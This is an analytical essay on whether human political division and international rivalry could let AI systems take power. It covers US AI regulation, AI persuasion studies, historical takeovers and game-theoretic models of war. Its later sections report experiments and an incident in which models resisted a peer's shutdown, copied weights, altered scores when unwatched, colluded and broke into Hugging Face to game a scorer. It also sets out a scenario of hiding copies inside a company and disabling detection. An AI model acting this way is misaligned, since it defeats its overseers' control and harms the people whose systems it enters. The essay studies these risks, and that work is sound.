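The gap between the parties ranges from 5 points to about 25, even between two almost identical questions. It is not clearly growing. It was 24 points and then 22 in the two Annenberg surveys, the only ones here that repeat a question. There is near-consensus on the most basic limit. About eight in ten people, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

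Limits on the most advanced AI also have wide support. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted its development to be slow and heavily regulated, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its results deserve some caution, and only 48% of respondents to the Politico poll favoured a pause. Most respondents to the institute's survey still expected somebody to build superhuman AI. In Park and Tegmark's model, believing that the other side is bound to win makes people less willing to make sacrifices for unity.

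Party matters much more when a question names politicians. When the Annenberg centre asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any policy area tested, which the centre's researchers take as a sign that AI is less polarised than other issues. However, it is far wider than the 24-point gap in the same survey over whether the government had done too little. Agreement about AI might not last if the parties' leaders took opposite sides.

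Political division and distrust may already be preventing agreement on limits. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the race. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in November most Republican and Democratic voters opposed having a new data centre in their area. The issue still helped Democratic candidates, and most of the Republicans who opposed a new centre voted for their own party.

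### The dispute over who makes the rules

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have passed their own AI laws. According to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Many companies want one national standard that would override state laws.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, along with officials of both parties, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband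 money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the president has no authority to remove state laws.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. EPIC says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuits led to the change. If they did, Colorado failed to keep a limit because a company and the federal government opposed it, not because Coloradans couldn't agree.

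Congress came closer to a compromise in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the leading developers would have faced an audit every six months. Trade unions and consumer groups protested, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

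In July Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would apply only to developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and it would bar states from adding their own requirements on disclosing risks, outside audits or reporting incidents. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed making the federal requirements a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

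The quarrel crosses party lines. In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors from both parties ask Congress to handle national and international risks while leaving states to protect consumers, workers and children. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which everyone on the panel agreed that AI needs more oversight. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposed the three-year suspension because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, replied that conflicting state rules are hard to follow and cost small companies most.

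Premise 2 fits part of this history. People who all say they want limits have spent more than a year arguing over who should set them, and there is still no national law. But divided authority has also protected limits. Connecticut was able to pass a broad AI law in 2026, over CCIA's objections, because neither the White House nor the industry had persuaded Congress to stop it. A more unified American government, led by a president who opposes regulation, would probably place fewer limits on AI.

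### Other explanations for weak limits

Lobbying is another obvious factor that could explain the failure to agree on limits, though the industry does not always get its way. In Connecticut, the tech trade group CCIA testified against the bill and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. CCIA also claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

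Lobbyists seem to do better when one person can make the decision. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, lobbied the Trump administration for months before it agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Division can also help lobbyists, since a company has an easier time against opponents who are busy arguing with each other.

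Disbelief in the danger of AI explains less of the failure to agree on limits than one might expect. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans in the Politico poll thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In each political camp, 17% thought it almost certainly would. But people who believe in the danger may not treat it as a priority. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November, though many may have been concerned about a local data centre or an electricity bill.

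Fear of China probably explains more. Respondents to the Politico poll were split over whether to slow AI development if it meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans wanted the country to develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down. When a Fox News poll in December 2025 made voters choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose the careful approach. People seem to want both safety and the lead, so their answers depend on how a question describes the trade-off.

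If so, rivalry between countries weakens limits within them. Premises 1 and 2 would then share a cause, making them more likely to come true together.

Voters also doubt the people who would write and enforce the rules. About four in ten trust neither party on AI, according to the AP-NORC poll, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party would handle it better. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. These voters might want strict limits and still oppose a new agency to enforce them.

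Finally, even when most of a country agrees on limits, a few officials who disagree can keep those limits from becoming law. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, but he can veto any bill that Congress sends him. The Democrats' new majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are too small to override a veto without Republican votes.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a useful test of premise 2. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group to work on AI safety. If they help pass binding limits under a president who dislikes such limits, the premise will look too pessimistic. If the FRONTIER Act fails because its two authors cannot agree on state laws, that will be a clear example of the premise. A veto would be evidence about the presidency more than about division.

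### How persuasive AI has become

AI may make people more or less divided, because turning citizens against each other or bringing them together requires changing their minds, and AI is now very good at that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political.

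The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who canvass the public, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Some returned after eight more hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

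| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI won by giving people more information, faster. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, the average number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

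Claims could persuade people even when they were false. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was false.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. By then, AI's effect on donations had also disappeared.

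### Whether AI widens division or narrows it

None of these experiments measured division. Persuasion widens division if each side uses AI mainly to harden its own supporters' views, and narrows it if AI brings opponents closer. Hackenburg and colleagues' results slightly favour narrowing, because AI's advantage over people was greatest with participants who disagreed at the start. Of those who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. But the researchers assigned these conversations, and outside an experiment people may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

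A campaign could also use AI to invent supporters. One operator with enough computing power could run thousands of online personas that post, reply and agree with one another, making a fringe opinion look popular or a moderate one look unpopular. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations, and evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. The same methods could make critics of AI seem more extreme, or more hostile to each other, than they are.

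The results so far have been less dramatic. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI disinformation disrupted neither the 2024 nor the 2026 American elections, and credits voters with being quite discerning. That is hard to reconcile with participants' failure to notice false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Persuasive AI may instead have had little effect because few voters will spend 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in those experiments, discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot, and because the effects of a single conversation mostly fade within months. People who talk to the same assistant every day might be easier to influence.

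Laws on AI would restrict the companies that build these assistants. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could sway public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a developer made its assistant slightly less favourable to AI regulation, the change would be hard to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues report no case of this. Cheap persuasion could equally help a small campaign group against a rich company.

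AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024), 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But other experiments, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the outcome depends on what the chatbot's operator wants.

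Mediation is a more direct way to reduce division. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave small groups in the United Kingdom divisive political questions to discuss. Each member wrote an opinion, and an AI system drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. However, the participants were volunteers with nothing to lose by agreeing, and nobody was funding efforts to divide them.

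A mediator of this kind could help Trahan and Obernolte find wording on state laws that both would accept, but it could do much less about a president who does not want a law or a company that profits from delay.

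## Whether AI systems would gain from human conflict

An AI mediator is a third party that helps two sides settle a dispute. In his *Sociology* (1908), the German sociologist Georg Simmel also described a third party that profits from a quarrel between two others, which he called the *tertius gaudens* (Latin for "the third who rejoices"). Under premise 3, AI systems gain the power, which puts them in this position.

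An outsider can gain from a conflict between two rivals just by waiting. The rivals may watch each other so closely that neither can stop the outsider from taking what it wants. They may also compete for its help, as when two large political parties each need a small party's votes to form a government. Or the outsider can start a quarrel and keep it going, an old tactic called "divide and rule".

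AI systems could gain authority from human conflict without provoking it, even if they had no aims. An army that lets AI choose targets because it fears its enemy will decide faster has given AI authority, whatever the system's aims. An AI system would need an aim and a plan to provoke conflict deliberately. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario that Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, described in 2016. In it, a superintelligence that people might switch off sends its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promises to help them dominate the world. The offer would appeal mainly to governments that already had enemies, so human rivalry would give the AI somewhere to escape to.

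A third party can profit from a conflict and still be far from dominant. A small political party courted by two large ones loses its influence when they form a coalition, and a company that sells weapons to both sides in a war doesn't govern either of them. To become dominant, a third party has to turn a temporary advantage into power that the others can't take back, even together.

### Two third parties that took power

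Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Mexica ruled an empire of millions from the island city of Tenochtitlan. Their most important nearby enemy was Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought them for decades. The Tlaxcalans attacked the Spaniards and then joined them. In 1520 the Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. Tlaxcala could have killed the survivors, but took them in. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and at least tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders.

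The Tlaxcalans had good reason to see the Mexica as the greater danger. They had long experience of the Mexica and little reason to expect that a few hundred foreigners would end up in charge, but Spain went on to rule Mexico for three centuries.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argues that a small force with only modest advantages in technology and cunning can conquer a large region quickly, even while its own members are fighting each other. In 1520, for example, the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its soldiers. If Kokotajlo is right, AI systems could take power from people without being vastly superior to them or united. Smallpox helped the Spanish, but Kokotajlo points out that Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports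 around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without the help of an epidemic. However, Portugal gained ports and sea routes there, much less than Spain gained in Mexico.

The Mamluks of Egypt were servants who took over from their masters. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who had fought his own relatives for power, bought Turkic slave soldiers because he trusted them more than free ones. He died in 1249 while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. The Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders, but the new sultan, Turanshah, began to favour his own followers over the Mamluks, and they killed him in May 1250. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

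This case is closer to the argument about AI, because quarrels among the rulers led one of them to arm the people who replaced his family. The Mamluk leaders quarrelled too, and soon began to murder one another. In 1260 Baybars took the throne after helping to kill the sultan Qutuz, but power stayed with the Mamluks.

| What the winner needed | Cortés | The Mamluks | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
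| Armed force | Mostly local allies | Their own weapons and training | Would depend largely on people |
| Knowledge of local politics | An interpreter, Malintzin | Years of service to the sultan | Extensive written knowledge |
| Supplies that opponents could not cut off | Ships from the Caribbean and Spain | Egypt's taxes, once in power | None |
| Aims of their own | Land and wealth | Safety and position | Uncertain |
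| Enough unity to win | Yes, despite infighting | Yes, despite infighting | Uncertain |

AI's clearest weakness is its supplies, because people run the industry it depends on. The Mamluks similarly had to keep buying boys from abroad to replace their soldiers, and they managed this by controlling the treasury. An AI system that controlled rich companies could likewise pay people to make its chips, as long as they were willing to sell.

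Both cases are also on the list because the third party won, so they show that such a victory is possible but not how often it happens. Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. The Janissaries, an Ottoman corps that began as slave soldiers, deposed several sultans, but in 1826 Mahmud II shelled their barracks and abolished the corps. To estimate how often third parties take power, a historian would have to count all the outsiders and armed servants who had a similar opportunity, including the many who never tried.

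### Whether AI systems would act together

Competing companies and states build AI systems for different purposes. A system that works as intended would serve its owner, so an American military system and a Chinese one would work against each other. If every system worked as intended, a human side would win any war and premise 3 would be false. An alliance of AI systems against people is therefore mainly a concern if the systems are misaligned.

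Some people hope to use misaligned AI systems with different goals against each other, for example by rewarding each for reporting the other's misbehaviour. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a LessWrong essay, argues that this would fail with several systems far more capable than people. It begins with three technical reasons. Very good reasoners might think so similarly that they could predict one another's actions and cooperate without communicating. They might also be able to inspect one another's code and build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their aims. Finally, they could hide messages in ordinary text without people noticing.

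The essay's main argument is simpler and requires none of these abilities. In its example, two colonial powers that hate each other arrive in a tribe's territory. The tribe offers to lead one of them into a trap in return for protection from the other. The offer is reasonable, but the two powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. At those meetings, one power hints at the tribe's offer to win a concession. The other becomes suspicious and makes a better offer, and the two divide the territory. This requires no loyalty between them. They exclude the tribe because they can bargain faster with each other than with it. AI systems might have the same advantage over people.

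A commenter on the essay replied that misaligned systems would be selfish and would therefore naturally oppose each other. In the commenter's view, systems that cared at least partly about people could form a coalition around that concern, which would give people powerful AI allies. The rest might form a rival coalition out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. This is a good objection if some systems are at least partly aligned, but the essay assumes that none are.

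Cortés's conquest partly supports each side. It depended on an alliance between groups with very different aims, but he was an outsider and his Tlaxcalan allies were local. They bargained with him despite the barriers of language and distance. Fast communication makes it easier for rivals to reach a deal, but they will want one only if they fear someone else more than each other.

Even a war among AI systems might not help people, though it could give them time to act or a chance to support the less dangerous side. If AI systems had already taken control of the economy and the weapons, people could be in much the same position as wildlife in a war zone that hunters have left, which sometimes thrives but has no influence on how the war ends.

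### Experiments on protection and collusion

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether current AI systems help each other against their users' wishes. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that could lead to another model being shut down. All the models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the other model. They deliberately put errors in their answers, changed settings to disable a shutdown, or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to another computer.

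Some models assigned to grade other models did so accurately when they appeared to think people were watching, but altered the scores otherwise. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the instructions did not mention protecting anyone. The models learned about their "peers" from documents in the simulated workplace.

The researchers suggested several explanations, according to another Fortune article (2026). The models might be imitating the way people protect each other in their training data, or have a general aversion to harming others, or feel "something resembling AI solidarity". Of these, only solidarity would give much reason to expect AI systems to side with each other against people.

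*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on LessWrong, confirmed the main results in five of the models, including the finding that models resist a peer's shutdown more if they have worked well with it before. It also tested what happened when the colleague at risk was a human employee who might lose their job. The models protected the human and the AI colleague to a similar degree, with no significant difference. That fits a general aversion to harm better than loyalty to other machines. It also suggests that some of this behaviour could favour people, although the models would still be ignoring instructions.

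*Colosseum* (2026) describes tests of groups of AI agents that were supposed to cooperate on a shared task. When the researchers gave some agents a secret channel, most models showed a tendency to collude at the group's expense without being asked. However, they often planned to collude and then did not do it. An AI alliance against people would have to be much more reliable, because a single member could ruin it by failing to play its part or by reporting the others.

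### The Hugging Face incident

The most extensive cooperation between AI agents so far happened by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its account on six days of work inside OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

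The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out about a tenth of all work assignments. The agents agreed on ways to reserve shared equipment and to veto one another's plans, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents whose time was nearly up and pressed them to make such sacrifices. The agents also got in each other's way and sometimes quarrelled.

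METR looked for the agents' motives in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Many had been given impossible tasks and wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They also wrote about wanting to help their "peers" and recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Of the agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. At least one refused and called the activity malicious, according to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

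The agents were trying to get a passing score and faced the same obstacle. None of this shows that they shared a wish for power. When the attack revealed nothing useful about the test, the agent that had assigned the most work seemed to stop pursuing it, though its record ends soon afterwards. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, despite trying to fool the scorer.

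The incident was also a poor test of whether AI systems with different aims would ally. A single internal OpenAI model carried out most of the activity. Greenblatt's evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, accounted for only about 5%. Copies of one model with similar instructions already have much in common. Agents from rival companies, or from countries at war, might have behaved very differently.

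But the argument only requires AI to seek power as a means to other goals, and the agents acquired passwords and control of computers because these might help them get a passing score. The incident is therefore evidence for an early part of premise 3, that a large group of agents can cooperate to gain access nobody gave them, even for a trivial goal. It is not evidence that they could keep that access, since Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out within days.

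Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the takeover scenario she describes, agents would hide a group of copies inside an AI company, disable the systems that could find it, and recruit newer models as the company built them. The company would hand over more of its work to these models, until they controlled the development of future AI. By then governments and armies might depend on the same models. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be capable of the first step, hiding a group inside a company.

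One commenter suggested a simpler interpretation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped. This is compatible with Cotra's warning, since a system can be dangerous whatever causes its behavior. But her "more than halfway" is only an impression, and the later steps of her scenario are much harder than the first. Human rivalry would also matter most in those later steps, because a company or government that feared falling behind would be slower to take its work back from AI.

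METR could not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. It also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. An agent's written reasoning is a useful guide to why it acted, but it may be incomplete.

### War between people and AI

AI systems might also become one of the warring sides. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard theory of war to this possibility. He assumes that the AI systems have aims that conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and are together about as powerful as humanity. The assumption about power matters because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

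He starts from the idea that war is wasteful, so two rational sides should prefer a deal. Suppose they are competing for a fixed quantity of resources. Let p be the chance that AI would win a war, and d the share of the resources that the war would destroy. War is worth p(1 − d) to AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. These add up to 1 − d, so a deal leaves an extra d for them to share. If AI has a 30% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, war is worth 24% to AI and 56% to people. Both would prefer any deal that gave AI between 24% and 44%.

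Human division could help AI even without a war. If quarrels among people raised AI's chance of winning a war from 30% to 50%, the smallest share it would accept to avoid one would rise from 24% to 40%. People would therefore have to give up more to keep the peace.

One of Goldstein's three reasons why people and AI might fail to make a deal is that they may disagree about who would win a war. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, no deal is possible when AI rates its chance of winning more than 25 percentage points higher than people do. For example, if people think AI has a 20% chance, they will insist on at least 64% of the resources. If AI thinks it has a 50% chance, it will insist on at least 40%, and the two demands add up to 104%.

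Such disagreements are plausible. Test scores do not measure how an AI system would fight, nobody has fought such a war before, and each side would have reason to bluff. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. Leaders who think of AI as just a tool may not realise that they have an opponent to bargain with.

A second reason is that AI may be growing stronger. Suppose there are two periods with equal resources, and AI has a 10% chance of winning a war now and a 90% chance later. A war now would settle who controls both periods but destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting now is therefore worth 1.44 to people (0.9 × 0.8 × 2). If they wait, they can have at most all of the first period's resources and 28% of the second's, because AI will then be able to insist on 72%. That is worth 1.28, so people do better to attack now, even though both sides would prefer a lasting peace. AI could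 promise not to use its later strength, but it could not make people believe it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which rivals cannot make a deal both would prefer because neither can be sure the other will keep it.

AI could also have a reason to attack first if it expected people to attack. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma between people and AI, in which both might strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. The dilemma is hard to solve. For example, any agreement about an off-switch would change the balance of power, because it would weaken either the AI system that accepts one or the people who give one up.

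The third reason concerns how a war might escalate. Goldstein gives each side a choice between a limited war and a total one. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and its opponent gets nothing. With these payoffs, limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to choose it too.

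Human enemies often contain their conflicts by stopping at obvious limits, such as a coastline, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. These limits work partly because both sides have something similar to protect. AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be inside human cities. People would then have nothing comparable to spare in exchange for AI sparing their civilians.

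A war also requires AI systems to act together. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike at the companies that use them, then pooling money, and eventually forming police forces and collecting taxes. They could also begin as rebels in a weak state, where civil wars are most common, and found their own state if they won. A human leader in trouble at home might also start the conflict, blaming AI for unemployment and attacking it to distract the public, as some scholars think Argentina's rulers did with the Falklands War in 1982.

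Goldstein's remedies address these causes. People could measure AI's abilities better, limit how fast they grow, and stop AI systems from improving themselves. They could also make the two sides more alike, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. Trade and property rights would give AI more to lose from a war. Because democracies rarely fight each other, he also suggests giving AI systems citizenship in existing democracies or setting up a democratic AI state.

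Some of these remedies could cause the outcome they are meant to prevent. AI systems with votes, property and territory would have power that people could not easily take back, and if there were enough of them, they could become the dominant party peacefully. Limits on growth avoid this problem, but rival developers would have to accept them. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways and tying each one to a particular country. That would make them less likely to combine against people, but it would also give every country at war its own loyal AI, and war creates pressure to delegate to it.

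His theory shows how a war could start between rational sides. It does not show that AI systems will have the aims and organisation he assumes, or that they would win. If they lost, people would remain in charge.

### The sceptics' case

Several writers think that stories of AI taking power exaggerate what intelligence can do. Adam Elkus argues this in "AI Can't Beat Stupid" (*The New Atlantis*, 2023). In one story he criticizes, an AI system escapes from its developer, wins the cooperation of China and Iran, spreads discord in the West, and then exploits conflicts inside China to get more computers. The AI system in this story is Simmel's third party at its most active. Elkus objects that the machine's plans always work in such stories, and only the people run into difficulties.

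Elkus borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, for everything that goes wrong when people try to carry out a plan. Vladimir Putin had a large army and a network of agents in Ukraine, but the 2022 invasion went badly, partly because his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. An AI system that depended on human helpers would have the same trouble. Some would lie to it or cheat it, and others would act against their own interests in ways it could not predict. Drivers for Uber and Lyft have already worked together to trick the software that sets their fares. Elkus accepts that this does not decisively refute the fear of an AI takeover.

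In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They argue that a capable system has only the power that people give it or fail to keep from it, so people can limit that power without solving alignment. Engineers already do this with other dangerous systems by restricting access, monitoring, and building in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system would have to perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones.

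James Fearon, whose theory of war Goldstein uses, is also sceptical. Rendall and colleagues report that he doubts anyone can usefully define superintelligence, and that he points out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect. An AI system could design a new weapon in an afternoon, but someone would still have to find the materials, build a factory and train people to use it.

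In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI was a large threat to humanity's survival or that it was no threat.

Results from 2026 have weakened some of the sceptics' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed professional canvassers, which makes that prediction look doubtful, although the sums were small and the effect faded. The result also counts against Elkus's view that clever talkers have little power over other people.

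The Hugging Face incident also weakens the idea that AI will gain access only as fast as people learn to trust it. Nobody decided to trust those agents with another company's computers. They got in without having to win over many people, so the human friction that Elkus describes did little to slow them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure that better isolation and monitoring, among other standard remedies, could address. Hugging Face stopped the remaining agents by cutting off their access, which supports that reply. But these agents mostly did not try to hide from people, and it is less clear that ordinary remedies would work against agents that did.

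Elkus's main point has held up better. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers. But after reading a research paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and they spent the following days looking for ways around that check, which OpenAI had never switched on, as far as METR could tell.

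## Whether people and states unite against a shared danger

If AI systems began to gain power, people could still put their quarrels aside and take it back. Premise 4 is that they would not do so in time. The best-known reason to doubt this premise comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks.

In July 2025 Hinton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that no country wants AI to dominate humanity, however much national interests differ. According to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, he did not expect governments to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, but thought they could work out together how to train AI that does not want to get rid of people. He compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union cooperating against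 the spread of nuclear weapons while aiming missiles at each other.

In an interview that month, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at about 20%, though he called such numbers gut feelings. He accepted that the United States and China each fear losing an AI race to the other, but said joint work on preventing a takeover would be the "thin end of a wedge".

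His objection succeeds only if every government stands to lose from an AI takeover and its leaders believe that one could happen. Governments must also be able to help each other early enough to prevent it, without weakening themselves against their rivals.

The claim about shared interests is the strongest part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues agree that no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States had reason to help because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

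The campaign against smallpox is an even better example. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide effort in 1958 and donated huge quantities of vaccine, and an American doctor led the main phase. Nobody has caught the disease naturally since 1977. But the Soviet Union was also secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, so rivals can evidently cooperate against a danger while competing over it, as Hinton expects.

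### The price of cooperation

Hinton thinks rivals would lose little by cooperating to prevent an AI takeover. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) quotes him as saying that the techniques for making AI benevolent "may be moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. If so, a country could share its safety methods and keep its lead. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports him as saying that any country that found a good method would be very happy to share it.

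Some safety techniques also make AI more commercially valuable, so a government might hesitate to share them with a rival. For example, safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers like those rated highly. The method made models better behaved and also far easier to sell as chatbots.

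Slowing down costs much more than sharing research. Suppose two governments each decide whether to hold back from building dangerous AI, and that neither loses anything if both do. If either presses on, each expects a loss of T from the risk of an AI takeover. A government that holds back alone also falls behind its rival, which costs it a further R. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then costs (1 − p)(R + T) on average, while pressing on costs T, so holding back is better if

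p > R / (R + T)

| Loss from falling behind (R) | Expected loss from AI takeover (T) | Trust needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% |

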